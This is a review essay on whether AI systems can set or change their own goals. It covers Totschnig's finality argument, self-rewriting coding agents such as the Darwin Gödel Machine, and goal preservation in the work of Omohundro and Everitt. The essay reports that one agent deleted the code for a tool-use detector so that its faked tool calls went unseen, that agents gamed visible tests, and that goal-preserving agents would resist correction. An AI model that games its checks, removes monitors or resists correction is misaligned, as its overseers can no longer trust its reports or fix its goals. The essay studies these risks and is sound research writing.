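Even a system that could rewrite its final goal might have no reason to. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and attributes it to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and others who write about the long-term prospects of AI. They argue that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal and has no higher goal that could justify changing it. For example, an agent that wants to make as many paper clips as possible would refuse to switch its goal to stamps, because it would then make fewer paper clips.

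People seem to change their final goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that human minds are the untidy product of evolution and have no truly final goal, unlike a properly programmed machine. Totschnig grants that this is probably right in some cases, but he rejects the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its beliefs about the world.

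Totschnig's first reason is that an agent's beliefs affect what it takes the goal to mean. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the paper clip maker has to decide whether an object is still a paper clip if the agent has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. Petersen thought designers might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on theories too. The meter, for example, is defined by the distance light travels in a certain fraction of a second. If the theories behind such terms turn out to be wrong, the agent will be like a modern chemist whose instructions refer to phlogiston, a substance people once thought was released by burning.

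Totschnig counts this reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, which seems too generous. A doctor who learns that bloodletting harms patients changes the treatment but still aims to help them. Sometimes, though, the old instructions fit several new readings equally well, as they might for the chemist. The agent then has to choose one, which gives it a modest role in setting its own goals.

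His second reason is that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would pursue only goals it considered valid. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from an individual's will. Totschnig expects that a general AI would change its original goal whichever view is right.

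This claim is stronger, and harder to accept. An anthropologist can understand why a community forbids a food and still eat it. Similarly, an AI could understand that people expect goals to be justified without caring whether its own goal is. And if it did adopt goals because they fit values it recognized, those values would be the standard at issue in the regress argument. Totschnig's best answer would be that values are objective, so an agent could discover them, as people discover that 17 is prime, rather than have them imposed on it. But philosophers remain deeply divided over whether values are objective.

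Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, uses computer science to argue against the finality argument. The argument requires an agent that predicts the results of its actions perfectly, and no such agent can exist. An agent might therefore change its goal by mistake, through an action it expected to leave the goal unchanged. It might also lack the time to find the best action and settle for one that is good enough, even if that action alters its goal. Some planning systems don't maximize anything, but aim for "enough paper clips" and are finished once they have enough. But Dennis notes that researchers have not agreed on how such a system would add new goals of its own.

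These points refute the claim that a rational agent would never change its final goal. They are weaker support for the claim that it could choose one, because an agent whose goal changes by mistake has not chosen the new goal.

Dennis also disputes whether a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. Suppose an agent whose highest goal is to serve humanity makes paper clips while people need them, then judges that there are enough and turns to something else. Totschnig would presumably say that it lacks full autonomy because its highest goal is fixed. Dennis finds this unclear, and expects that many people would call the agent fully autonomous because of how it behaves. Unlike "maximize paper clips", "serve humanity" leaves an agent to work out almost everything about how to live, so how much a goal leaves open may matter more than whether someone else set it.

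The finality argument also hardly applies to an agent with several final goals, the kind Wang recommends in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*. An agent that wants both paper clips and a quiet workshop could give up paper clips for the sake of quiet. It would be judging one final goal by another, as the woman who had worked too much did.

### The invariant core

In his 2012 commentary on the review of architectures, Wang wrote that nobody can expect a system to learn everything or to make every decision about its own design, and that "no matter how autonomous a system is, it needs an invariant core." Thórisson and Helgasson agreed that every AI system needs such a core, at least in the form of some low-level operating principles, if it is to be predictable to some degree.

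Both sides described the core as necessary, but there are two arguments for this, and they have different consequences. The first is logical. As with the levels of self-programming, a system always changes itself under some rule that it isn't changing at that moment. That rule can itself change later. A club must follow its current rules when it votes to amend any of them, including the rule for voting on amendments, but it could eventually replace every rule it started with.

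The other argument, which is about prediction, does require something permanent. A designer who wants to know how a system will behave in ten years needs some part of it to stay the same until then. Thórisson and Helgasson make this kind of argument, so their case for a permanent core applies only if designers need to predict the system's behavior. A system without such a core would be possible, but its designers could not rely on it. Thórisson repeated the point in 2017, writing that a system with no protected principles would develop in a completely unpredictable way. He added that a stable core helps the species survive in nature, whereas in a machine it serves the designer.

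A system's goals can change even if its core of operating principles is fixed. In NARS, for example, the original goals can lose their influence while the rules of inference stay the same. A designer who wants to predict what the system will pursue, as well as how it will reason, must also put the goals in the core, as AERA's designers did. Whether this would reliably keep a system safe is a separate question.

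A core of operating principles also affects which goals a system pursues. A NARS that had lost every original goal would still use its designers' formulas to select among the remaining ones. The regress argument can therefore end at an unchosen rule for ranking goals, rather than at a goal that someone wrote down.

### Who should supply the goals

Thórisson has made two statements about the source of a system's goals that seem to conflict. In 2012, he and Helgasson told Mavridis that full autonomy requires self-sufficiency "in the sense that a system should make its own goals." They added that it may accept goals from others but should decide each case for itself. In 2017, Thórisson assumed that an agent's drives, which he also called its top-level goals, come from outside. He wrote that a designer provides them so that the machine serves its purpose, just as evolution gave living things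 the drives to survive and reproduce.

The statements are easiest to reconcile if "its own goals" in 2012 means the goals below the drives. The rest of the 2012 exchange supports this reading, since Thórisson and Helgasson considered the exploration robot a very clear case of autonomy even though its makers had set its high-level goals. In 2017, Thórisson still wanted systems that could come up with their own subgoals, and he thought an adaptive system should sometimes modify or abandon a goal it could not achieve.

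On this reading, the robot decides for itself whether to map a cave or follow a river, and whether to accept a geologist's request for a rock sample, but it judges these options by drives it never had a chance to refuse. This position is consistent, and reasonable for an engineer who wants a useful machine. However, "full autonomy" then means much less than it does for Totschnig, and less than the words "make its own goals" suggest.

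Another possibility is that the 2012 statement described an ideal and the 2017 one a practical assumption. This is plausible, since structural autonomy, as he and Nivel described it in 2009, extended to a system's motivations. If that was still the ideal in 2012, he and his colleagues had settled for bounded autonomy in AERA by 2013.

If "its own goals" meant only the goals below the drives, AERA could become fully autonomous with its drives still locked. If full autonomy included the drives, AERA's designers deliberately ruled it out. The first explanation fits the 2012 text better, because Thórisson and Helgasson were discussing whether a system should accept goals from other people. A system can refuse such goals, but its designers install its drives before it can refuse anything.

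## What systems that rewrite themselves or pick their own tasks have shown

In 2012, Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin knew of no agent that had improved its performance by changing its own architecture while running. Several teams have since built agents that rewrite much of their own code and measured whether the rewriting helps. Their experiments also give some evidence on whether a system that changes how it works also comes to pursue different goals.

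### A machine that proves each change

The theory came long before the experiments. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous proof uses a statement that refers to itself.

The machine starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite bad at its job. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the cost of each action and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also contain a utility function, which gives the machine its goal. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life, T:

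u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher produces candidate rewrites and attempts at proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, even the searcher.

Even a rewrite that improves the machine passes this test only if making it now is worth more than continuing to search. Suppose a delivery robot finds a rewrite that would make its route planner 10 percent faster. If it kept searching, it might find one that made the planner twice as fast, and the right-hand side includes the value of that chance. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice open to it, given its utility function and provided that its axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't have to calculate exact utilities. It may be able to prove that a faster planner is worth the time needed to install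 it without calculating the exact gain.

The Gödel machine would reach level three of self-programming, because it can replace the principles by which it writes programs. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the old one's standard. People supply the original function, which Schmidhuber calls "an arbitrary user-defined utility function" in *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history and prospects.

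The machine has to skip any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, and a real machine would also run out of time before proving many statements that are provable.

### How much a machine can prove about itself

Nivel and Thórisson objected in 2009 that the machine would need complete axioms for both its problem and itself. They thought this was far beyond the reach of formal methods because modern hardware and operating systems are so complicated and varied. These systems also change quickly, so engineers would need universal standards before they could apply the theory, and such standards take at least twenty years to establish. Ikon Flux therefore learns by experiment instead.

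Proofs about software have since become easier to produce. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4, but AI systems can now write software proofs that a computer checks step by step, so it is no longer safe to assume that describing real software formally takes too much work.

But such proofs usually establish much less than a Gödel machine would need. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof like this for the delivery robot's new planner would rule out such crashes, but it wouldn't show that the planner would find better routes through next year's traffic. Proving that would require axioms about traffic, which could be wrong even if a computer had checked every step of the proof. So AI-written proofs weaken the objection as it applies to the machine's own software, but hardly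 at all as it applies to the world.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They pointed out that a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Nobody can prove which will happen, so finding out requires trying the tool.

The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of surrounding code called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite the scaffold but not the model.

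The system runs for 80 rounds and produces a new agent in each. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent later.

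The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. A descendant wrote a tool that replaces a single passage and makes no change if that passage occurs more than once. Another addition had the agent attempt a problem several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the leading human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks.

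An automated engineer could have produced gains like these without improving itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the original agent made every change, even after better coding agents had been produced. The scores rose at first but soon leveled off, which is good evidence that self-improvement contributed to the gains.

In another comparison, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. It also did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. This result supports a 2012 warning by Thórisson and colleagues that self-programming on its own gives a system more ways to go wrong. The archive protects against such damage without requiring every change to be an improvement. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score when they were made.

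When researchers pick the best of 80 agents, its score partly reflects luck on the tasks used to pick it, so tests under new conditions are more convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the score on Polyglot, to 28.9 percent. A scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only slightly, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

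The Darwin Gödel Machine reaches level two, since a new editing tool is a new primitive action. It also reaches part of level three, because making several attempts and choosing among them is a new principle for composing programs. But it can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping agents, and people supplied the benchmark used to judge success.

This is close to the evidence that McCall and Franklin asked for. The main difference is that each change takes effect in a new copy, so a disastrous change disables only that copy. Live-SWE-Agent, another system from 2025, comes closer to changing itself while running. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it alters its scaffold, especially its tools, while solving a software problem.

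These systems partly support Thórisson's view that a system can rewrite only what it can understand. The agents rewrite the readable scaffold around the language model but not the model itself, which provides most of their ability.

### Later self-rewriting agents

Other teams have varied the design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best agent so far makes the next change to its own code. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare several attempts before changing anything. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the AI judges evolve along with the agents. The scores for SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

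| System | Reported result | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | From 17 to 53 percent on part of SWE-bench | Benchmark tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Benchmark tests |
| Hyperagents | From 8.4 to 26.7 percent on Polyglot | Benchmark tests, and human decisions for reviewing and grading |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | From 50.8 to 93.3 percent on Polyglot | Benchmark tests |
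| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1 percent on DeepSWE, against 68.8 percent for the same model in a standard scaffold | Benchmark tests, plus AI judges that must agree with tests or human decisions |

The rows are not a ranking of the systems, because the language models and tasks differ. All five systems can write new tools and change how they approach a problem, so they reach level two and at least part of level three. Hyperagents goes furthest into level three.

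The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the record of their whole family. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the system pools results:

family score = successes of the agent and its descendants / all their attempts

Suppose agent A has solved 6 tasks out of 10 and its descendants have solved 20 out of 50. Agent B has solved 4 out of 10 and its descendants 30 out of 50. A's family score is 26/60, or 0.43, and B's is 34/60, or 0.57. The system is therefore more likely to choose B as the next parent, although A is better at programming.

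The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses each change more carefully, by comparing attempts. A single failure could have many causes, but if an agent fails two tasks in a similar way, the cause is more likely to be something the two attempts have in common. An agent can also study how an agent from another family solved a task that it failed. The improvements carried over to a different language model, which scored 96.9 percent on Polyglot with the evolved scaffold.

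A simple model that Liu and colleagues use in their simulations suggests how scores can rise so steeply. They treat a scaffold as a list of L features, of which d are wrong, and assume that each task needs k features to be right:

P(success) = ((L − d) / L)ᵏ

If 20 of a scaffold's 100 features are wrong and each task needs five working features, the agent succeeds 33 percent of the time. Correcting ten of the faults raises this to 59 percent. Real scaffolds don't divide neatly into independent features, but the example shows that repairing a tenth of a scaffold can nearly double its score.

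The Red Queen results show that the benefit also depends on how much reasoning the language model does. Iacob and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the evolved scaffold beat the standard one by 13.3 percentage points. The lead fell to 8.9 points at medium effort and 2.7 at high effort, where the scores were 85.7 and 83.0 percent. The search used low effort, so it may have found substitutes for reasoning that the model does anyway at higher effort. Such substitutes would still be useful, since reasoning costs money, but they would be a smaller achievement than the low-effort scores suggest.

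### Improving the way a system improves

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. The procedure suits programming, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at rewriting code. In other fields, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at changing its own program, as might happen if it learned to write better poetry.

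A hyperagent is a single editable program in which one part performs a task and another part changes the program, including itself. In one experiment, hyperagents practiced predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training. During the runs, they built a way to track scores across generations and a memory for lessons. In one memory entry, a hyperagent recorded that a recent change had gone too far and made it predict acceptance for 94 percent of papers.

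Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. They measured the gain in the share of grades that matched those of human experts:

| What they transferred | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that performs the task | 0.10 |
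| Only the part that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes changes, so the hyperagents had learned something general about improving agents. This result is the experiments' clearest evidence of useful learning at level three.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The untrained grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so much of the rise may have come from fixing the format, which revealed ability the language model already had. The original hyperagent usually failed to fix even the format in 50 attempts, so the difference between the two is real, but perhaps less impressive than 0.63 suggests.

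It is also unclear whether the gains build on one another. After 200 rounds of further self-modification, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 on grading and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state in *Hyperagents* that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the language model, the tasks, or how the system chose parents and scored agents.

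The work on reward functions comes closest to a system that sets standards, because each function defines success for a robot. But the hyperagents set the robot's goals in order to meet a goal the experimenters had given them. During practice, the experimenters judged each function by whether the robot learned to walk forward, and in the final test by how high it raised its body.

### When an agent games its test

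One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows what can go wrong when an agent can rewrite the code that its evaluation depends on. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its test results without running the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect the problem, they had the scaffold add special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use.

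The system ran for 150 rounds, and the highest possible score was 2. One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing text about tools it had not used. Another scored 2 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The agent still made up tool use, but the detector had nothing to find. The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

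The selection process rewarded a high score, but from the start the score had measured something different from what the team wanted. The ability to rewrite the scaffold let the agent exploit that difference to score highly. This does not show that the agent had acquired a new goal.

Such gaming is common even when agents optimize other programs rather than themselves. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints an earlier version of its study, which tested agents that repeatedly improved a piece of code using visible test results. In 73.8 percent of the attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips, the visible score improved but performance on hidden, more realistic tasks did not. The same happened in 46.8 percent of the attempts on a set of algorithm problems.

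Self-rewriting doesn't always make agents game their tests more often. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tracks successive descendants of an agent called AIDE. On 38 cases not used to select the agents, the original gamed its tests in 55 percent, one descendant in 39 percent, and a later descendant in 32 percent. A version improved by people did so in 39 percent. Nobody measured gaming when deciding which agents to keep.

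One possible reason is that AIDE², the self-rewriting form of AIDE, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes. A trick that raises only the visible score would then not help an agent's descendants. The sample is small, and the study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the change, but it shows that rewriting can alter an agent's behavior in ways that nobody selected for. This change was welcome, but the same process could presumably produce an unwelcome one that went unnoticed for just as long.

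Iacob and colleagues also tried to improve the judges. An AI reviewer from a system with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written research papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human ones, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80 percent of the time. However, correcting the bias this way made it less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer.

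AI writers that evolved under such reviewers had 40.5 percent of their papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, up from 21.8 percent. One member of the panel came from the same search as the writers, and no human reviewed the papers, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer them. The reviewers used during evolution had to keep doing well on past human decisions, so the system could revise its standard of success only within limits set by people's judgments.

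None of these experiments shows a self-rewriting agent adopting a new final goal, but they weren't a fair test of whether one could. An agent that spent its time on something other than the scored task would score badly and leave few descendants, so selection would tend to remove such agents. A new goal that didn't lower the agent's score might survive, but nobody looked for one.

### Forming a goal after a surprise

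Some systems choose what to do next without rewriting their code. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent forms a new goal when events don't go as it expected. A supply boat on its way to an island might proceed like this:

1. It detects a discrepancy. It expected clear water and finds oil.
2. It looks for an explanation, and decides that a nearby tanker is probably leaking.
3. It forms a goal, which is to warn the coast guard.
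4. It manages its goals by deciding whether to send the warning before or after delivering its cargo.

An ordinary planner would take the oil into account only if it interfered with the delivery, and would then look for another route. The boat instead checks whether the delivery is still the most important thing to do. AERA also responds to failed predictions, but mainly by learning a new model of what happened.

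Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) tested the approach in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. Their agent, ARTUE, had to handle unexpected events in a simulation that the US Navy used for training. They compared the complete agent with versions missing some components and found that each component contributed to its performance. This is reasonable evidence that reconsidering goals helps when plans break down, at least in the kinds of situations ARTUE's designers had prepared it for.

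ARTUE is at level one of self-programming because it composes its plans from actions it already has. Its designers supplied the knowledge that connects situations with goals, and the scenarios determined what counted as success. Similarly, the supply boat could form a goal that nobody had given it for that voyage, but only if someone had already supplied the knowledge that leaking tankers matter.

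### Choosing what to practice

Curiosity gives an agent something to do when nothing has gone wrong. AERA's interview agent lacked it, and could learn only when something surprised it. A simple form of curiosity rewards an agent for finding anything new or unpredictable, but such an agent can waste its life watching random noise, which never becomes predictable. A common remedy is to reward learning progress:

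learning progress on a goal = recent success rate − earlier success rate

Suppose a robot arm already touches a ball in 95 percent of its attempts and can never reach the ceiling lamp. Its success at pushing a block has risen from 30 to 50 percent. Its learning progress is zero for the ball and the lamp and 0.2 for the block, so it practices with the block. When it stops improving at that, it moves on to another task without anyone having to schedule the switch.

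Romero, Bellas and Duro (2023), in *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures*, looked for architectures that could do more than choose from a list. By their account, ACT-R pursues a goal that the designer has set, CLARION and LIDA select among several such goals, and Soar also derives subgoals from them. They found only two architectures, GRAIL and IMPACT, with motivational systems suited to discovering goals that the designer did not know about. Both generate goals for themselves and use improvements in competence as the motive for learning the skills to reach them. Of the two, only GRAIL had controlled a real robot. (Their table puts a third architecture, iCub, at the same level, but their discussion does not.)

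Language models can now invent their own exercises too. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set programming puzzles and solve them. A typical puzzle might give a short program and an input and ask for the output. A computer ran the program to check the answer, so the method needed no exercises written by people. If s is the share of attempts in which the model solved a puzzle, the reward for setting that puzzle was:

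reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for setting a puzzle that it solves in two out of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. It therefore gains most by setting puzzles that are hard but not impossible, which is a rough way of aiming for learning progress.

Practice on these self-chosen puzzles raised the models' average scores on separate tests of programming and mathematics. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion, and 13.2 with 14 billion.

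GRAIL and Absolute Zero reach only level one, by composing behavior or programs. They learn mostly by adjusting numerical parameters, and neither rewrites its own learning method. Both have much more control over what they work on than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can rewrite its tools but always works on the tasks it is given. An agent can therefore have a lot of freedom to choose its tasks but little to rewrite itself, or the reverse.

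In both systems, though, designers decided that improvement was worth pursuing. The robot arm chooses the block because someone made learning progress rewarding, and it cannot evaluate whether it should prefer something easier or more useful. Learning progress is the standard that the regress argument says the system did not choose. This standard does not specify which skills the system will acquire, and even the designers may not be able to predict them.

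In the Absolute Zero experiments, a version built on a Llama model wrote, while devising a puzzle, that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues rightly treated this as a safety concern. The remark looks like a change of purpose, but it may be an overblown description of the model's task, which was to write a puzzle that would be hard to solve. Finding out would require observing what the model did when outsmarting people no longer helped it set a good puzzle.

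## Whether designers can keep control of the goals

The Llama model's remark about outsmarting humans may have meant nothing, but designers would want to prevent a real change of purpose, or at least be able to correct it. Researchers disagree about how far they could do this. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expects a capable agent to protect its final goals, so a mistake in them would be hard to correct. Wang expects an intelligent system's goals to change with experience whatever its designers do, so people have to educate it. The designers of AERA and of a later system, Holon, want to limit what a system can change about itself or keep it open to new orders.

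### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. In much the same way, a father would refuse a pill that would make him perfectly content but stop him caring about his daughter, because he cares about her now. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Omohundro's premise is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it, which gives the agent a reason to keep whatever goals it has.

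This argument is powerful because it assumes little about the agent. It applies equally to an agent that collects stamps and one that cures diseases, and it doesn't require an instinct for survival or a wish for independence. The finality argument that Totschnig disputed rests on similar reasoning. The most troubling implication for designers is that the agent has a reason to stop them from changing its goal.

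Everitt and colleagues wanted to know exactly when the argument holds. In their model, each action affects the world and can also change the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function (which scores each course of events from 0 to 1) for the next step. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but they were looking for an agent that would be safe even with that much freedom.

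The agent adds up its expected scores r, giving less weight to later ones:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the score is r at every step, the sum is r / (1 − γ).

One example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program discovers that, because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move will replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

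The program can therefore keep its goal or switch to one that every situation satisfies. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program would earn 0.6 per move on average if it kept trying to win, but only 0.1 if it stopped caring and moved carelessly. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the two options differently, counting from the next move:

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | How it expects to play after switching | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
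|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Carelessly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches, like a father who takes the pill because he will be content afterward. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no preference because it doesn't realize that the switch would affect how it plays. It might ruin itself by accident, as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer.

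The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by that function. It can still rewrite itself, for example to calculate faster. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified. The new theorem covers all of the best policies, so the agent can't make a harmful change by picking the wrong one.

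Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since they define the agent as one that pursues its original utility and correctly predicts the effects of changing itself. The theorem is more useful for showing what can go wrong. Omohundro's argument that an agent will preserve its goals fails if the agent can't foresee what a change would do to it, or if it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.

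### What goal protection leaves out

The realistic agent protects its utility function, but that function may not match what its designers intended. The chess program would keep its goal, but it might still tamper with the software that runs the board so that it received rewards for games it hadn't won. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule this out.

If the goal is wrong, protecting it makes matters worse. Suppose the designers realize that they wanted the program to teach beginners, not crush them. Once they change its goal, it will win less often and earn only 0.2 per move by its original standard. This would reduce the value of its future from 6 to 2, so the program would give up anything worth less than 4 to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist such corrections. They add that a realistic agent whose utility function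 changes as it learns what people value will prefer to stop learning.

The theorem also assumes an agent with a single utility function that stays in place unless the agent itself replaces it. NARS instead has many goals, each with its own desire-value, and nothing combines them into one ranking of possible futures. The theorem covers changes that an agent chooses, but goals in NARS mostly change without any such decision, while the system is working on something else. For example, a derived goal can outlive its parent through goal alienation.

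A NARS could still come to protect a goal. If it learned that it charges its battery only while it has the goal of charging it, keeping that goal could become a derived goal. But the derived goal would have to compete for attention with all the system's other goals, and it might lose. In a system like NARS, then, other tendencies can outweigh the one Omohundro's argument describes.

### Wang's case for education

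Wang defended his view in an exchange that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) published as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Muehlhauser was then the director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both men thought that AGI, under some definitions, was likely within the century, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research so that the first superhuman system would be safe, but Wang thought this plan was a mistake.

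Wang's main argument is that an intelligent system adapts, so its goals come to depend on its experience. Two systems with the same design and initial goals can therefore develop very different goals. To determine their goals, a designer would have to control everything that happens to them, which is practically impossible. Wang compares designers to parents, who cannot be required to have only babies who will never become criminals, but who can bring up their children well. He therefore expects a friendly AI to be mainly the result of "proper education, not proper design".

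Wang also doesn't think fixed goals would be enough. People agree on so little that he wonders where a specification of those goals would come from. A system with good goals can also do harm in a situation it doesn't understand. For example, a household robot whose only goal is to help might mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. If designers also fixed all of the system's knowledge and resources, they might be able to guarantee its safety, but Wang would no longer call it intelligent.

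Wang's preference for several goals over one supreme goal fits the idea of educating the system, and so does the suggestion by Hahm and colleagues to re-enter the original goals now and then. Like a teacher repeating a lesson, a designer who re-enters the goals doesn't control what the system will conclude from them, but does make it less likely to forget them.

Wang calls education the main approach to making AGI safe, but says that even controlling a system's experience can't guarantee safety. In 2012 he had no developed theory of how to educate a machine, and he expected people to learn most of it by interacting with "baby AGIs". He concluded that researchers cannot work out how to make an AGI safe before they know how to build one.

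### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced one to preserve its final goals. He quoted Bostrom's version of the goal-preservation argument and said it applies to a very broad range of agents, including those with limited knowledge and resources. He also thought that knowing a capable system's final goals would make its behavior easier to predict. For example, if a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* in 30 minutes, people can be fairly confident that it will, even if they can't foresee every jump.

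Wang had already written that the initial goals will not always dominate a system's decisions. He never discussed Bostrom's argument in detail. When Muehlhauser first cited Bostrom's paper, Wang couldn't open it and guessed that it made additional assumptions. The argument does assume that an agent judges changes to itself by its final goals, and NARS doesn't give original goals that authority.

NARS is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every adaptive system will protect its original goals. It is much weaker evidence about the advanced systems that concerned Muehlhauser. The best-tested version of NARS has learned to play Pong and to choose between symbols, and nobody knows whether the goals of a much more capable version would still drift. A system that could foresee the consequences of losing a goal would have more reason to prevent the loss.

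Muehlhauser also argued that safety research doesn't have to wait for an AGI. People can't tell a machine to do what humans want partly because they don't know what that is, and he argued that philosophers and computer scientists can already work on this question. He favored a machine that would learn human values and then work out what people would want if they knew more, although he admitted this looked impossible at the time. Wang ended the exchange without replying to this point. It seems right even on Wang's own view, because a teacher has to decide what to teach.

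The comparison with children also raises safety concerns. One reader commented under the dialogue that people are terrible at educating children, and that a machine would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults predictable. The reader argued that if Wang was right, trying to build such a machine sounded deeply irresponsible. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, which led to the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A third pointed out that people could control a machine's upbringing far more closely than a child's. For example, a teacher could save a copy of the machine before each lesson and return to it if the lesson went badly, though this would help only if the teacher noticed what had gone wrong.

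### A seed with locked drives

AERA's designers share Wang's view that a system should learn nearly everything from experience, but they prevent AERA from rewriting the drives in its seed. They try to constrain the system's growth this way without deciding beforehand what it will learn.

At its best, the AERA proposal avoids a weakness in each of the other two. Years of learning might gradually change a NARS's original goals, but they can't rewrite AERA's drives. A realistic agent keeps its goal because it calculates that it should, and it may miscalculate. AERA's drives don't depend on such a calculation, because the system has no access to their code.

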